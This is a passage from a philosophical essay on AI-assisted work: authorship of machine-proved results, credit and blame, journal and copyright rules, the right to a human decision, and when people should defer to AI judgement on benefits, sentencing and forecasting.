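For another result, the author wondered whether a colleague's algorithm could replace an existing approach based on network flows, and asked the model to try it. If the author had preferred the flow-based approach, the work would have gone differently. Under Cao's conditions, this author therefore has a much better claim to authorship than Khanna, Putterman and Song, although a model did much of the proving in both papers.

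Answerability is a separate matter. Khanna, Putterman and Song can answer for the algorithm because they verified it, so they can explain why it works and defend it against a challenge. A teacher can do the same for Euclid's proofs without having thought of any of them.

Sometimes nobody can explain a result when it appears. In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, and Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that apparently almost none of the proofs had yet been understood by a human. One proof established the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for many years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help. A computer had checked the proof, so mathematicians could rely on the theorem before anyone could explain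 why it was true. OpenAI could answer for its decision to publish, but that would not help a reader who could not follow the argument.

### Credit and blame

Other researchers quickly began to build on the spanning tree algorithm. Zadeh (2026), in *Lowerbound for Minimum Spanning Tree*, gives a method that needs fewer than 5.824 comparisons per link, compared with 944 in an earlier paper. Zadeh gives Khanna, Putterman and Song the usual academic credit for the proof of the linear-time result, although they had said that its main ideas came from a machine.

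Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues (2023) argue in *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* that credit and blame are often unequal for users of generative AI. In Klenk's summary, people who use AI help expose themselves to blame if things go wrong but do not deserve corresponding praise if things go well. This is plausible partly because carelessness can be enough for blame. Someone who publishes a false, machine-written story about a neighbour deserves blame for not checking it, but they would deserve credit for a brilliant machine-written essay only if they had contributed to its brilliance.

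Cao presents the asymmetry between blame and credit as a pattern in how people react. Users usually decide whether to publish an output, so others hold them accountable for the harm it causes, but the public and institutions tend to give the system part of the credit for whatever is good. Experiments can test whether people react this way, but they cannot show how much credit anyone deserves.

Formosa and colleagues (2025), whose results Cao cites, asked 602 participants about a human author who received help with a short novel. In six versions of the scenario, the author received a low, medium or high degree of help from either a person or an AI system. The more help the author received, the less authorship, creatorship and responsibility participants attributed to them. Whether the helper was human or AI made no difference to these ratings.

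These results count somewhat against the asymmetry as a claim about public attitudes, because responsibility fell along with authorship. But responsibility for a novel differs from blame for harm. People might judge someone more harshly for publishing a machine-written medical leaflet with the wrong dose in it, however much help that person had received.

Epstein and colleagues (2020) ran an experiment on AI-generated art. According to Cao, people who read a description of the AI as an agent with its own way of evaluating art shifted some credit and responsibility from the artist to the technology's developer, even if the artist had made the final selection. The experiment predates today's language models, but it is a good reason to distrust intuitions about authorship that depend on how someone describes the machine. Artists who want the credit have a motive to call the system a tool, while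 companies advertising it have a motive to call it a collaborator.

The asymmetry is smaller if we assign credit and blame for particular contributions. Khanna, Putterman and Song deserve credit for verifying and clarifying the proof, and would have deserved blame for missing an error in it. The asymmetry remains for someone who puts their name to a whole text after doing almost nothing to it. That hardly seems unfair, because they could have read the text more carefully or left their name off it.

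### What journals and copyright law require

Most major medical and bioethics publishers do not accept language models as authors, according to Earp. They hold that models lack moral agency, cannot take responsibility for their output and do not meet the authorship criteria of bodies such as the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors. Many do allow people to use a model to polish or clarify their own text if they disclose this.

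Disclosure can be thorough. *Space-Optimal Spanning Tree Algorithms in Bounded-Deletion Streams* (2026) names three models and lists what each one did, including drafting one of the main sections, refining an algorithm and checking proofs. It also states that the authors reviewed all of this material themselves and "take full responsibility for the content of this paper".

The case against AI authors is stronger if it rests on accountability rather than answerability. A model can give reasons on request, even if they don't always reflect how it reached its output, but a journal cannot sanction it. A rule that only excludes models also leaves open which people qualify as authors. Three researchers who had verified a machine's proof could take responsibility for it, but so could three people who did not understand it. Their declaration would make them owners of the paper only in Hobbes's sense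 of having authorised words that another produced.

*Ethical LLM-Assisted Research* (2026) sets a higher standard, which it calls human guidance control. Researchers must define the problem, the assumptions and the criteria for verification, and remain able in practice to correct, redirect or reject work they have delegated. They also accept an obligation to explain, defend or reconsider the grounds for their claims, so someone who could not follow their own proof would not meet the standard.

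Under this framework, Khanna, Putterman and Song could qualify as authors if they had set the direction of the work, because researchers may delegate reasoning as well as writing. Cao's account is stricter about where the ideas come from. The more lenient standard suits science, where readers mainly need to know whether a claim is true and who can defend it.

Journals have trouble enforcing even the simpler rules. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) notes that academic authors often fail to disclose their use of models. It also warns that people who only passively proofread a model's text may reflect less and miss sloppy arguments. Editors usually see only the finished manuscript, so they cannot tell whether the author's reasons shaped it.

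Schuklenk has edited the journal *Bioethics* for a quarter of a century. In *Why journal editors should stop policing authorship* (2026), he grants that generative AI may force us to divide authorship into separate roles, with different criteria for different kinds of work. The spanning tree paper would be easy to describe this way, since its authors have already said who had the ideas and who checked them.

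Copyright depends more narrowly on who determined a work's expression, because it doesn't protect ideas. In January 2025, the US Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone give too little control over an AI system's output for users to count as its authors. This resembles Cao's objection to relying on the first idea. Someone who asks for a cat in boots has supplied an idea, and the system has determined how the picture expresses it. People can still hold copyright in the parts they write themselves and in their own creative changes to the output.

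Cao makes no claim about the law, and Cao's conditions for authorship can give a different answer from copyright law. If Nadia directed her eulogy entirely through prompts, she could meet all of Cao's conditions and still not be its author under copyright law. Similarly, a journal might consider a scientist a legitimate author if they prompted a complete draft, checked every claim and could defend the results, yet the scientist might own no copyright in the text.

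## The right to a decision made by a person

Readers of a machine-drafted paper mainly need someone who can vouch for it. A defendant awaiting sentence or a patient hoping for treatment may also have a claim to a decision made by a person. Susienka argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) that making some decisions without a person wrongs the people affected, even when human experts would have reached the same result.

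Her complaint would remain even if engineers removed every bias and error and made every output easy to explain. It also differs from the worry about responsibility gaps, because in her examples everyone knows whose job it was to decide. A judge has duties to the defendant and a doctor to a particular patient, and she objects when they hand those duties to a machine, whether or not anything goes wrong.

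Many governments endorse some version of a right to a human decision, at least in their guidelines. *The right to human decision* names the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union and the United States among them. Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists in October 2026 that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight, according to Catholic World News. Susienka asks for more than oversight, since a person can oversee a process without considering anyone who goes through it.

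### From respect to moral weight

Susienka starts from recognition respect, Stephen Darwall's term for the regard owed to anyone simply as a person. Esteem is different, because people earn it through their character or achievements. A judge may have no esteem for a man who robbed pensioners but must still treat him as a moral equal. For Darwall, this respect consists in giving proper weight to the fact that someone is a person when deciding what to do, so a polite letter afterwards can't replace it. Susienka's argument runs roughly as follows:

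1. Everyone has a claim to recognition respect.
2. When a decision could transform someone's life, recognition respect requires a decision-maker to see them as a particular individual and a moral equal. The decision-maker must also take responsibility for making this judgement about this person, aware of what it will mean for them.
3. Only a moral agent can do that. Current AI systems are not moral agents of the right kind, and a person who merely reports a system's output has not done it either.
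4. A decision that a system makes, or that a person merely reports, therefore denies the affected person recognition respect, even if it is correct.

Susienka calls the requirement in the second premise "bearing the moral weight". An invented case helps to test it. A judge has a clerk who always arrives at the sentence the judge would have given, and the judge stops reading the files and signs whatever the clerk writes. A defendant sentenced to 12 years in prison would have a complaint if he found out, although his sentence was the same and the risk of a mistake was no greater. The clerk had at least thought about him, but if the clerk were a piece of software, nobody would have considered what 12 years in prison would do to him before sending him there.

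Someone who thinks the defendant has lost nothing will reject the second premise, and Susienka can't prove them wrong. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh would probably reject it. According to Tasioulas (2024), in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, Volokh would in principle let AI replace judges if expert lawyers found its opinions at least as persuasive as those of human judges, holding that "what matters is the result, not the process". But many people would still feel that the defendant had a complaint after learning that the sentence was right, and that is hard to explain if only results matter.

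### What outsourcing does to the people who outsource

Susienka's second argument, which concerns the decision-makers, comes from the American philosopher John Dewey. He wrote in 1937 that democracy needs every mature person to take part in forming the values by which people live together. Dewey thought that people who feel shut out lose their sense of "effective responsibility" for their society. Susienka fears that citizens will lose it too if software works out what they want and acts for them. They would come to believe they have nothing to contribute, which she considers beneath their dignity.

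Suppose a statute requires ten years in prison for carrying drugs, and a judge has to impose that sentence on a frightened 19-year-old courier. The judge may conclude that the law is wrong and say so publicly. Software could apply the statute just as accurately, but no official would have had to face what the statute does. Susienka quotes the legal scholar Norman Spaulding, who holds that in a free society every statement of what the law requires also raises the question of whether to follow it. She gives examples of people who chose not to, including those who refused to obey the Fugitive Slave Act in the United States.

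This is a good reason to keep people involved in applying the law, but it gives the courier no right of his own. The loss falls on judges and citizens, and it comes more from a general practice than from any single case. People can also take responsibility elsewhere. Citizens who debated how a benefits model should treat statements by relatives might exercise more of Dewey's effective responsibility than an officer who had applied the same rule for 20 years. Whether people who delegate also lose their skill at judging is a separate, empirical question.

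### Related arguments and their limits

Several other arguments for human decisions sound like Susienka's but cover different cases. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (Binns, 2019) discusses individual justice, the idea that people should be assessed case by case on their own qualities and circumstances. The idea goes back to Aristotle's remark that general rules cannot deal properly with some human matters. Any model that learns from past cases falls short of this ideal, because it gives two applicants with the same recorded features the same result, based on what is known about earlier people like them. Binns suggests that a human in the loop might help by considering information and mitigating circumstances the algorithm leaves out.

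On that argument, a person should decide because a person can consider the case more fully, so the argument weakens as machines consider more. A language model can read the sister's entire statement, including facts that nobody designed a field for. Like an experienced officer, it still relies on patterns from other cases. Individual justice also has little room where the law allows only a fixed list of facts to count. Susienka's complaint would remain even if a system had considered everything about the applicant.

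She also draws on Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, who argued in 2015 that autonomous weapons cannot make moral judgements. They hold that moral judgement cannot be written down as a set of rules, and that it takes something like moral imagination, or the ability to perceive certain facts as moral considerations, which robots cannot have even in principle. This argument applies to decisions that call for moral judgement, but not to those that call only for measurement. A decision by any competent stranger would satisfy it, whereas Susienka thinks that a patient's own doctor owes the patient something a stranger does not.

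Robert Sparrow, whom Susienka quotes, wrote in 2021 that "Ethics is personal in a way that science is not". He thinks the force of an ethical claim depends partly on the life of the person who makes it. For example, a call to forgive a murderer means more from the victim's mother than from a passer-by. This may be a reason not to let a machine tell a defendant that he deserves prison, but it applies much less to telling an applicant that her medical evidence is out of date. The argument may be limited even in court, since defendants rarely know anything about their judge's life.

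Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, argues that we are right to care about how a decision is made as well as how it turns out. A robot judge might be less biased and more consistent than a human one, but he thinks it would sacrifice the reciprocity between fellow citizens that is central to the rule of law. A machine does not share in human solidarity, and nobody can hold it accountable as they can a human judge. The essay doesn't name a right, but a Schmidt Sciences profile of his later work, *Community Perspective*, gives the "right to a human decision" as an example of the new human rights he is developing.

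Reciprocity between citizens matters less in medicine, and Tasioulas accepts that accuracy may be all-important in diagnosing cancer. It is also unclear how his argument applies to an asylum seeker, who is not the judge's fellow citizen but whose life may depend on the ruling. Susienka's argument applies more widely, because recognition respect covers both asylum seekers and patients. But Susienka also has to explain why a patient should want anything from a doctor beyond the right answer.

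### Huq's case against a general right

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argues against a general right to a human decision in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), although Susienka lists him among the advocates of such a right. He limits his discussion to tasks that machine learning can plausibly do, meaning decisions made in large numbers with enough past data to support good predictions. These include decisions about welfare, hiring and bail, but exclude many of the questions that courts settle at trial. Within those limits, he finds that neither accuracy nor anything else justifies the right.

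Huq distrusts appeals to dignity because the word has so many meanings. A 2011 survey found five in the opinions of US Supreme Court justices alone. Susienka partly meets this objection by saying which kind of respect she means. Huq's more damaging objection is that a human decision may be less dignified than a machine's. In a busy welfare office, a powerful stranger may look over an applicant's failings, rank her in moments and perhaps take a dislike to her. A machine would not judge her that way, and Huq suggests that welfare claimants, who already suffer from stigma, might find a machine easier to deal with.

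Susienka writes that a life-changing decision about another person ought not to leave us cold, "and so much the worse for us if it does". By that standard, a hurried official who is unmoved by the decision fails the applicant too. On her account, people have a claim to a decision by someone who feels its weight. A right to a human decision guarantees very little by itself, because no court can order an official to feel anything.

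The requirement that a person make the decision is more practical if it concerns what officials do. A judge who has learned to stay calm can read the whole file, hear the defendant, think about what prison would mean for him and be willing to decide otherwise. That judge shows the defendant more respect than one who is sick with worry and reads only the summary. The law can help by giving judges enough time and the power to disagree, although it can't make them use either well.

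Another difficulty is the use of statistics to judge individuals. Susienka says that a person deserves a judgement about their own case and not "a report about people like me in certain limited respects". She exaggerates when she adds that probability gives us no information about an individual case. It is useful for a patient to know that an operation succeeds nine times in ten, and human doctors rely on such figures all the time. Huq points out that governments also use evidence about whole populations to justify seat-belt and vaccination laws, and asks why such evidence should be unacceptable for predictions about bail or parole.

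Huq does see a difference when the question is what someone has done. In an example he adapts from the philosopher Martin Smith, a laptop shows a blue screen 90% of the time. Its owner, who is out, infers from this that the screen is blue, while a friend walks past and sees that it is. Both have good grounds for their belief. But if the screen had been red, the friend would have noticed and the owner would still have believed it was blue. Only the friend's evidence is sensitive to the truth, as Nozick's theory of knowledge requires. Huq thinks this matters for deterrence and perhaps for blame. If courts punish people on statistics that would have been the same had they behaved well, the threat of punishment gives them no reason to behave well.

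The laptop example doesn't show that a person must decide, because a machine can use evidence about an individual and a person can rely on statistics. Susienka is more convincing when she says that someone has to take responsibility for applying a general finding to a particular person. A doctor who knows the success rate of an operation must still judge whether to recommend it to a patient who lives alone and is terrified of hospitals.

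Huq could reply that people have already taken responsibility. They chose the model's aim, its training data and the features it uses, so human reasons shaped its decisions before it received any applications. He concludes that the debate is about when people take part, not whether they do. Susienka agrees that people make choices throughout the design of AI systems, but she thinks these choices come too early, because the designers never considered the individual defendant or patient.

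They differ, then, over whether people can show others respect without considering each person individually. Sometimes they surely can. Legislators who set a speed limit never think about any particular driver, and a driver who is automatically fined for breaking it has little reason to feel demeaned. It is much harder to accept that designers could show a defendant enough respect by choosing good training data years before a system sent him to prison. So the stakes affect whether a person has to decide at all, as well as how much care the decision needs.

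The legal scholar T. R. S. Allan makes an argument close to Susienka's. He holds that the law can claim a citizen's allegiance only if the citizen can take part in its procedures as a morally responsible equal. Huq does not find this compelling, but admits he can't fully refute it without a theory of what makes a state legitimate.

Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". He discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. A conscientious official looked into the result and found the error. Huq thinks the important question is whether the system was flawed, because giving everyone in Taylor's position a human review might add more mistakes than it removed. Susienka thinks Taylor would have had a claim to that official's attention even if the check had been right.

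Huq would keep machines away from some decisions, including any with an ethical or normative element. But he bases these limits on what machine learning can do, so they would shift if the technology improved, whereas Susienka's would not. His boundary is also hard to find in practice. He would let machines make welfare decisions, but deciding how far to trust a sister's statement is a value judgement, as Zeiser's work on decision-support systems suggests. Huq could answer that people should make that judgement in advance and build it into the model. That would satisfy his concern for well-designed decisions, but no person would have considered the applicant herself.

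### Patients who prefer the machine

A patient with a shadow on a scan may care only whether the diagnosis is right. Susienka can accept most of this, because a doctor can rely on an AI diagnosis as on a blood test and still take responsibility for what to do about it. Susienka's own examples are mainly about proposed treatments and refusals to pay for them.

Tasioulas's 2024 chapter opens with a passage from Plato's *Laws* that clarifies the distinction. Slave doctors rush between their patients, who are also mostly slaves, and prescribe treatment without explaining or listening. The free-born doctor questions the patient and the patient's friends, explains the illness and prescribes nothing until the patient consents. Both doctors are human, so the slaves do get decisions made by a person, but they are shown very little respect. A modern doctor with an excellent diagnostic system could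 treat patients in either way.

Susienka would let people choose to have the machine make the whole decision, and says that someone from a group that judges have long treated unfairly might reasonably prefer an AI judge. People can therefore waive the right, which fits her first argument better than her second. If a defendant gives up his claim to the judge's attention, the judge no longer wrongs him by withholding it, but still loses the experience of deciding. If most defendants did the same, the harm to public life that worries her would occur even though they had consented.

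### Signatures and recognition

An agency could try to satisfy the right by having a person sign whatever its software recommends. Susienka doubts this would protect anyone's dignity. She expects few officials to override a system their employer bought to save time. She also quotes a 2019 report in which Karen Yeung warned that such officials may become "moral crumple zones", taking the blame for harm while having only partial control over the system.

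Nevada planned an arrangement of this kind for appeals over unemployment benefits. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes a tool that reads the hearing transcript and the evidence and recommends approving, denying or modifying the claim. A human referee reviews the recommendation and signs the ruling if they agree. The tool was meant to cut the time for each ruling from three hours to five minutes. A referee who disagreed would have to revise the document, and the state agency would then investigate the discrepancy. A tired referee would have an obvious reason to agree, and even a careful one could hardly consider the claimant in five minutes, except perhaps in the easiest cases.

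The assumption that only people can give recognition may also be wrong. Susienka grants that AI systems are agents in a thin sense, since they pursue goals and respond to their surroundings, but she denies that they have the self-consciousness, bodily experience and shared vulnerability from which compassion can grow. A critic could answer that a system might give recognition respect without feelings, if such respect means giving someone's standing as a person its proper weight in a decision. If it also requires consciousness, we would need to know which systems are conscious, and philosophers don't agree on how to tell.

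As a fallback, Susienka argues that even an AI capable of bearing moral weight would lack the obligations that people have to one another. This is open to doubt, because judges acquire many of their obligations by being appointed, and a state could presumably appoint a machine. Her appeal to vulnerability is stronger, because a human judge knows what it is to fear prison or to miss a child, and a defendant can reasonably care whether whoever sentences him knows this too. That makes the premise plausible for present systems, but it doesn't establish that no machine could ever qualify. Susienka also warns that people already form attachments to chatbots and may believe that a machine recognises them when it does not.

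### How high the stakes must be

Susienka says the right applies where fundamental interests are at stake, especially life and liberty. Elsewhere she mentions liberty, health and relationships, and she leaves the exact boundary to public debate. Refusing someone a disability benefit is less serious than imprisoning them, but a woman who can't wash or cook without help may depend on the money for her health. The benefits officer has the power to decide her claim and a duty to decide it properly, though the officer has never met her and isn't bound to her as a doctor is to a patient.

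On Susienka's view, a refusal could meet Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions for meaningful human control and still wrong the applicant if nobody had considered what it would mean for her. The officer would have to open the file, read what her sister wrote, decide whether refusal was right for this woman and be prepared to tell her so. The model's draft might help the officer find the important pages, but the officer could rarely do all this in four minutes.

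An approval seems different. If the software had granted the benefit within an hour, the woman would hardly complain that no person had agonised over it. Susienka's argument doesn't explain this difference by itself, since nobody would have borne the weight of the approval either, but it could if respect demands more from those about to impose a serious loss on someone than from those who give her what she asked for. The agency could then let the model approve claims and leave refusals to officers. Huq objects to this one-sided review because some people with bad claims would also win, leaving less money for others who need it. That is a real drawback, but an agency might accept it to avoid refusing anyone help without a person having thought about them.

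Delay is harder to accept, because leaving people without income or justice until a human being is free shows them little respect. Tasioulas cites backlogs of 30 million court cases in India and 100 million in Brazil. Susienka concedes that AI may sometimes be the best option overall, though she warns that using it to clear backlogs gives governments less reason to hire and train people. Her argument is therefore more convincing as a case for a strong right that other needs can sometimes outweigh than for an absolute one. The right has great weight for a prison sentence and almost none for a parking fine. For a disabled applicant with no other income, it is probably closer to the prison sentence. The agency could respect her right without making her wait in poverty by paying her provisionally until an officer had time to consider the refusal.

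## The case for leaving decisions to the better judge

Paying the applicant while she waits protects her from hardship, but it doesn't make the officer's decision more likely to be right. Suppose officers get 12 claims in every 100 wrong and a model gets 7 wrong. An agency that handles 40,000 claims a year and insists on its officers' judgement will make 2,000 more mistakes a year than if it used the model. Some of those mistakes will leave disabled people without money for food, and those people may not care much that a person considered their case.

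People who would leave such decisions to the model can still value human judgement, which they think we can exercise in choosing whom to rely on. A patient who compares several surgeons' results and then follows the best one's advice is still running her own life, and she would be foolish to overrule the surgeon about where to cut. An officer has less excuse for overruling a better judge, because her mistakes harm other people. If she knows that the model decides claims better than she does but keeps deciding them herself because she values authorship, applicants get worse decisions for the sake of something that mainly benefits her.

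The philosophical anarchist Robert Paul Wolff would object to this kind of reliance. Coke (2018), a master's thesis on political authority, quotes his view that morality requires us to take responsibility and achieve autonomy "wherever and whenever possible". Taken literally, this is too demanding, because the patient could have spent ten years studying surgery and nobody thinks she had a duty to.

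Still, relying on someone is an exercise of agency only under certain conditions. The patient chose her surgeon, had evidence about the results and could have walked out. The officer may have had no say, if the agency bought the model, told her little about its mistakes and expects her to follow it. In that case the agency, not the officer, has delegated the decisions. Even an officer who studied the model's record and chose it herself would be the author of her decision to rely on it, but not of each refusal. Like Herbert with his hiring system, she could explain only why she relied on the model.

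### Authority as a service

In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), Raz asks what could justify subjecting one's will to another's. He answers with the service conception, which he had developed in *The Morality of Freedom* and which holds that authorities exist to help people do what they already have reason to do. Its central claim, the normal justification thesis, is that a person normally has authority over someone who is likely to conform better to the reasons that already apply to them by accepting that person's directives as binding than by acting on those reasons directly.

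If a doctor tells a patient to stop taking a drug, the patient already had a reason to stop, which was to avoid liver damage. The doctor is better at telling which drugs cause it. Authority therefore varies with the subject and the person. The same doctor may have no authority over the patient's choice of holiday, and much less over a pharmacologist with the same prescription.

Raz also holds that an authority's directive should replace a person's own weighing of the reasons. His example is an arbitrator's decision, which both parties expect to take account of the reasons on each side. *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right* (Himma, 2007) quotes him as writing that the decision is "not just another reason to be added to the others". If the loser weighed the original reasons again alongside the decision, they would count twice. An officer would make the same mistake if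 she treated the gap in the medical evidence as one reason to refuse and the model's recommendation, which already reflects the gap, as another.

Another argument rests on track records. If a source reliably outperforms you, mixing its verdicts with your own is likely to make you less accurate than simply adopting them. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) applies this argument to machines. A tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus gives some idea of how much accuracy mixing can lose. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of the ten best AI systems did almost exactly as well as a team of professional forecasters, while a team of all 274 systems lost to the professionals by about 12 points per question. The weaker systems presumably had some information to contribute, but including them made the team's forecasts worse overall.

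A perfect reasoner could add the model's output to everything else they knew and never expect to do worse. The case for replacing people with the model therefore depends on how badly they combine their own opinions with a better one. An officer who overrides the model improves accuracy only if more than half of her overrides are right.

### When to stop deferring

Lange rejects complete replacement. Even a very accurate system can lack information that the user has, and its success may persuade users that it has already considered everything they know. He also worries about a doctor who adopts an opaque diagnosis and stops thinking about the patient's symptoms, because the doctor then has a verdict but no understanding of the case. On his alternative, a user treats the output as a weighty reason alongside their own, and withholds or reconsiders deference in four situations:

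1. The question lies outside the area in which people have validated the system.
2. There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
3. A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
4. The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

A user who is in none of the four situations defers to the machine and adopts its answer, whatever they thought beforehand. In practice, this is closer to Raz's theory than Lange's description suggests. Raz's theory also has room for similar exceptions, because a directive about something outside an authority's competence was never binding.

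In the benefits case, the fourth situation is the important one. If the model's summary left out the sister's statement, an officer who has read the statement knows something the model may not have considered, and she should stop deferring. An officer who deferred from the start would never discover the omission. Lange's rule therefore requires more work than it first appears to, and officers will spend some of the time the agency hoped to save looking for reasons to disagree.

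*Against Deference to Authority* proposes keeping most of Raz's theory but replacing his special reasons to obey with justified habits of obedience, which will vary widely between people. Such a habit may suit an experienced officer, who could accept routine recommendations and slow down when a file looked odd, without deciding each time whether she was allowed to think about it. It would suit a new officer less well, because she would not yet know what an odd file looks like.

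### Where deciding for oneself matters more

Raz's second requirement, the independence condition, is that authority is legitimate only over matters where deciding well is more important than deciding for oneself. Suppose a system had an excellent record of predicting which marriages would last. Most people might be glad of an introduction, but they wouldn't think the record obliged them to marry whomever the system picked. People are supposed to choose whom they marry, even if they choose badly.

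The condition doesn't list such matters, and much of the disagreement about machine decisions is over which matters it covers. Someone who would let a machine decide benefits claims and someone who wouldn't let it decide anything could both accept all of Raz's theory.

Elena's choice about the painful operation is an easy case. It concerns the rest of her own life, so deciding for herself matters a great deal. If the reasons leave the choice open, a machine has no better answer to find, so the normal justification thesis gives it no authority over her. She may settle the matter by making a commitment of her own. The machine could still have authority on the medical facts, such as how many years the operation would give her.

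The dignity argument is harder to apply here. Raz's condition protects people who would otherwise decide for themselves, but the applicant was never going to decide her own claim. The officer would have decided it, and the officer has no strong personal interest in doing so, as she would in choosing a husband. If whoever decides owes the applicant recognition respect, a human decision is valuable because of what the applicant receives, not because the officer gets to make it.

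Raz also distinguishes conforming to a reason, which is doing what it favours, from complying with it, which is doing so for that reason. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* gives the example of Aaron, who has a reason to visit his grandmother in hospital but goes only because he hopes to run into someone he has a crush on. He conforms to his reason without complying with it, and although his grandmother gets her visit, he does not show her the respect she is due.

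An officer who adopts a correct recommendation to refuse may be in a similar position, because her decision fits the reasons for refusing, but she did not respond to those reasons herself. For most purposes that is enough, since a bridge is just as safe if the engineer took the load tables on trust. It isn't enough if part of what a person owes someone is to respond to their situation, as Susienka thinks a judge owes a defendant. To accommodate this view, the independence condition would have to cover matters where having a particular person decide is more important than getting the best available decision.

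Defenders of the better judge can accept this extension and still ask how much accuracy it would sacrifice. A defendant might reasonably give up a little accuracy for a human judge who has thought about him. He would be less willing if that judge were twice as likely to convict an innocent man, and the innocent men who went to prison would have the strongest complaint.

### Whether the theory fits machines

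Raz wrote about governments, courts and other authorities that people run. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026), which considers law-making with generative AI, draws on his work to hold that something can claim authority only if it can issue directives and communicate them to the people concerned, and only if those people can identify what the directives say without weighing the underlying reasons again.

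A language model can produce and communicate instructions, but the last requirement is harder to meet because the model's answer may depend on how the question is worded. Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* (2026) reports that small changes in the set-up of an evaluation can produce very different verdicts on the same ideas. If a benefits model recommended refusal under one wording and approval under another, the officer would have to use her own judgement to choose between them. If the agency fixed the wording in advance, she would get a single answer, but it would partly reflect the judgement of whoever chose the wording.

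*The Death of the Legal Author* also separates practical authority, which gives people reasons to act, from epistemic authority, which gives them reasons to believe something. A model's recommendation to refuse a claim is at most a reason to believe that refusal is correct. The officer's duty to act on it, if she has one, comes from the agency. Talk of "the authority of the model" can hide the source of that duty, which may be convenient for an official who has quietly made a policy of following the model.

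The title of Himma's article states the best-known objection to Raz, that being cleverer than someone doesn't give you a right to tell them what to do. This objection does less damage to the case for following machines than to the case for obeying governments, because hardly anyone claims that a model has a right to obedience. A person can have excellent reasons to follow a satnav without having a duty to obey it.

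It applies with more force to the agency. Raz's critics say that legitimate political authority needs a special bond between rulers and the people they rule, and in *The Problem of Authority* he considers whether consent or membership of a community could provide one. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, argues that the soundness of democratic decisions can't fully explain their authority. So even if the agency showed that its model was more accurate than its officers, it would not have shown that it was entitled to put the model in charge of people's benefits. A legislature might also have to agree.

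### Tools as parts of a mind

So far the model has been an outside adviser. In "The Extended Mind" (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that some tools are part of their user's thinking. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook he carries everywhere. When he wants to see an exhibition, he looks up the museum's address, while Inga, whose memory is normal, remembers it. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto believed the museum was at that address even before he looked it up, because the notebook does for him what memory does for Inga.

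In "Extending Minds with Generative AI" (2025), Clark argues that it is basic human nature to build thinking systems that include outside resources, and that we should think about AI with this in mind. If a model could be part of an officer's mind in this way, she would not be deferring to anyone by using it.

Clark and Chalmers count Otto's notebook as part of his mind because he consults it constantly, can get at its contents easily and trusts them automatically. They add, with less confidence, that he consciously endorsed each entry in the past and that it is there because he did. An officer using a model might meet the first two conditions on her first day. But a reviewer is supposed to avoid automatic trust, so the better she is at checking the model, the less it resembles Otto's notebook. Otto also wrote his own entries, whereas she never endorsed the model's contents and has never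 seen how much weight it gives to a sister's word.

The provider can change the tool as well. Otto's notebook stays the same unless he edits it, but a company can replace a model overnight without telling the officer. Brains also change without permission, through illness or lack of sleep, as a defender of the extended mind could point out, but no company decides when. If someone secretly rewrote Otto's notebook, we would think they had done something close to tampering with his mind. Anyone who takes the argument seriously should want strict limits on what providers may alter, limits that would be strange to demand for ordinary office software.

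The possibility of an update is a problem for deference as well, since a good record belongs to the version that earned it.

### What machines judge well

Forecasting provides some of the clearest evidence about which machines have earned deference. In Wilson's tournament, AI systems and people estimate the probabilities of future events, and the organisers score them once the outcome is known. Metaculus used 297 scored questions in its spring 2026 round, about events in the following months. A score below zero means that the team of leading AI systems did worse than the professionals:

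| Round | AI team's score against professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer result is a statistical tie. If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur about 93% of the time. Four of the ten professionals finished ahead of every AI system, so individual people did rather better than the team result suggests.

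The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) came to a similar conclusion from a separate test against people with outstanding forecasting records. Good Judgment, which supplies such forecasters to clients, disputes this in *Not So Fast*. It says it has not found language models to be as good in its client work, though it admits the sample is small. It also cites the professionals' large lead on Metaculus, but that lead has since disappeared. Its better point is that Metaculus asks only short-term questions, so the results are little guide to forecasts for the next decade.

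Under Raz's thesis, the leading professionals have no reason to follow systems that forecast only as well as they do. But most people forecast much worse than professionals, so the same systems could have authority over nearly everyone else on such questions.

Machines also do well at some parts of research. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote the code. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing for its experiments as the best human attempts needed to reach the same score, and it cost about a thirtieth as much.

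The evidence is different for decisions whose results nobody can score. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better and compared their answers with the preferences of experienced researchers. Across 92 pairs, the best model, Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher. Some models that were among the best at other tasks scored close to the 50% expected from guessing.

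With so few pairs, a model's score could easily be ten points too high or too low, so the models' ranking means little. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong also objected that neither people nor models had enough resources to reach a considered opinion, and estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal. But other tests suggest a similar weakness. Hall and Myers (2026) found in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

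### Why some track records are hard to get

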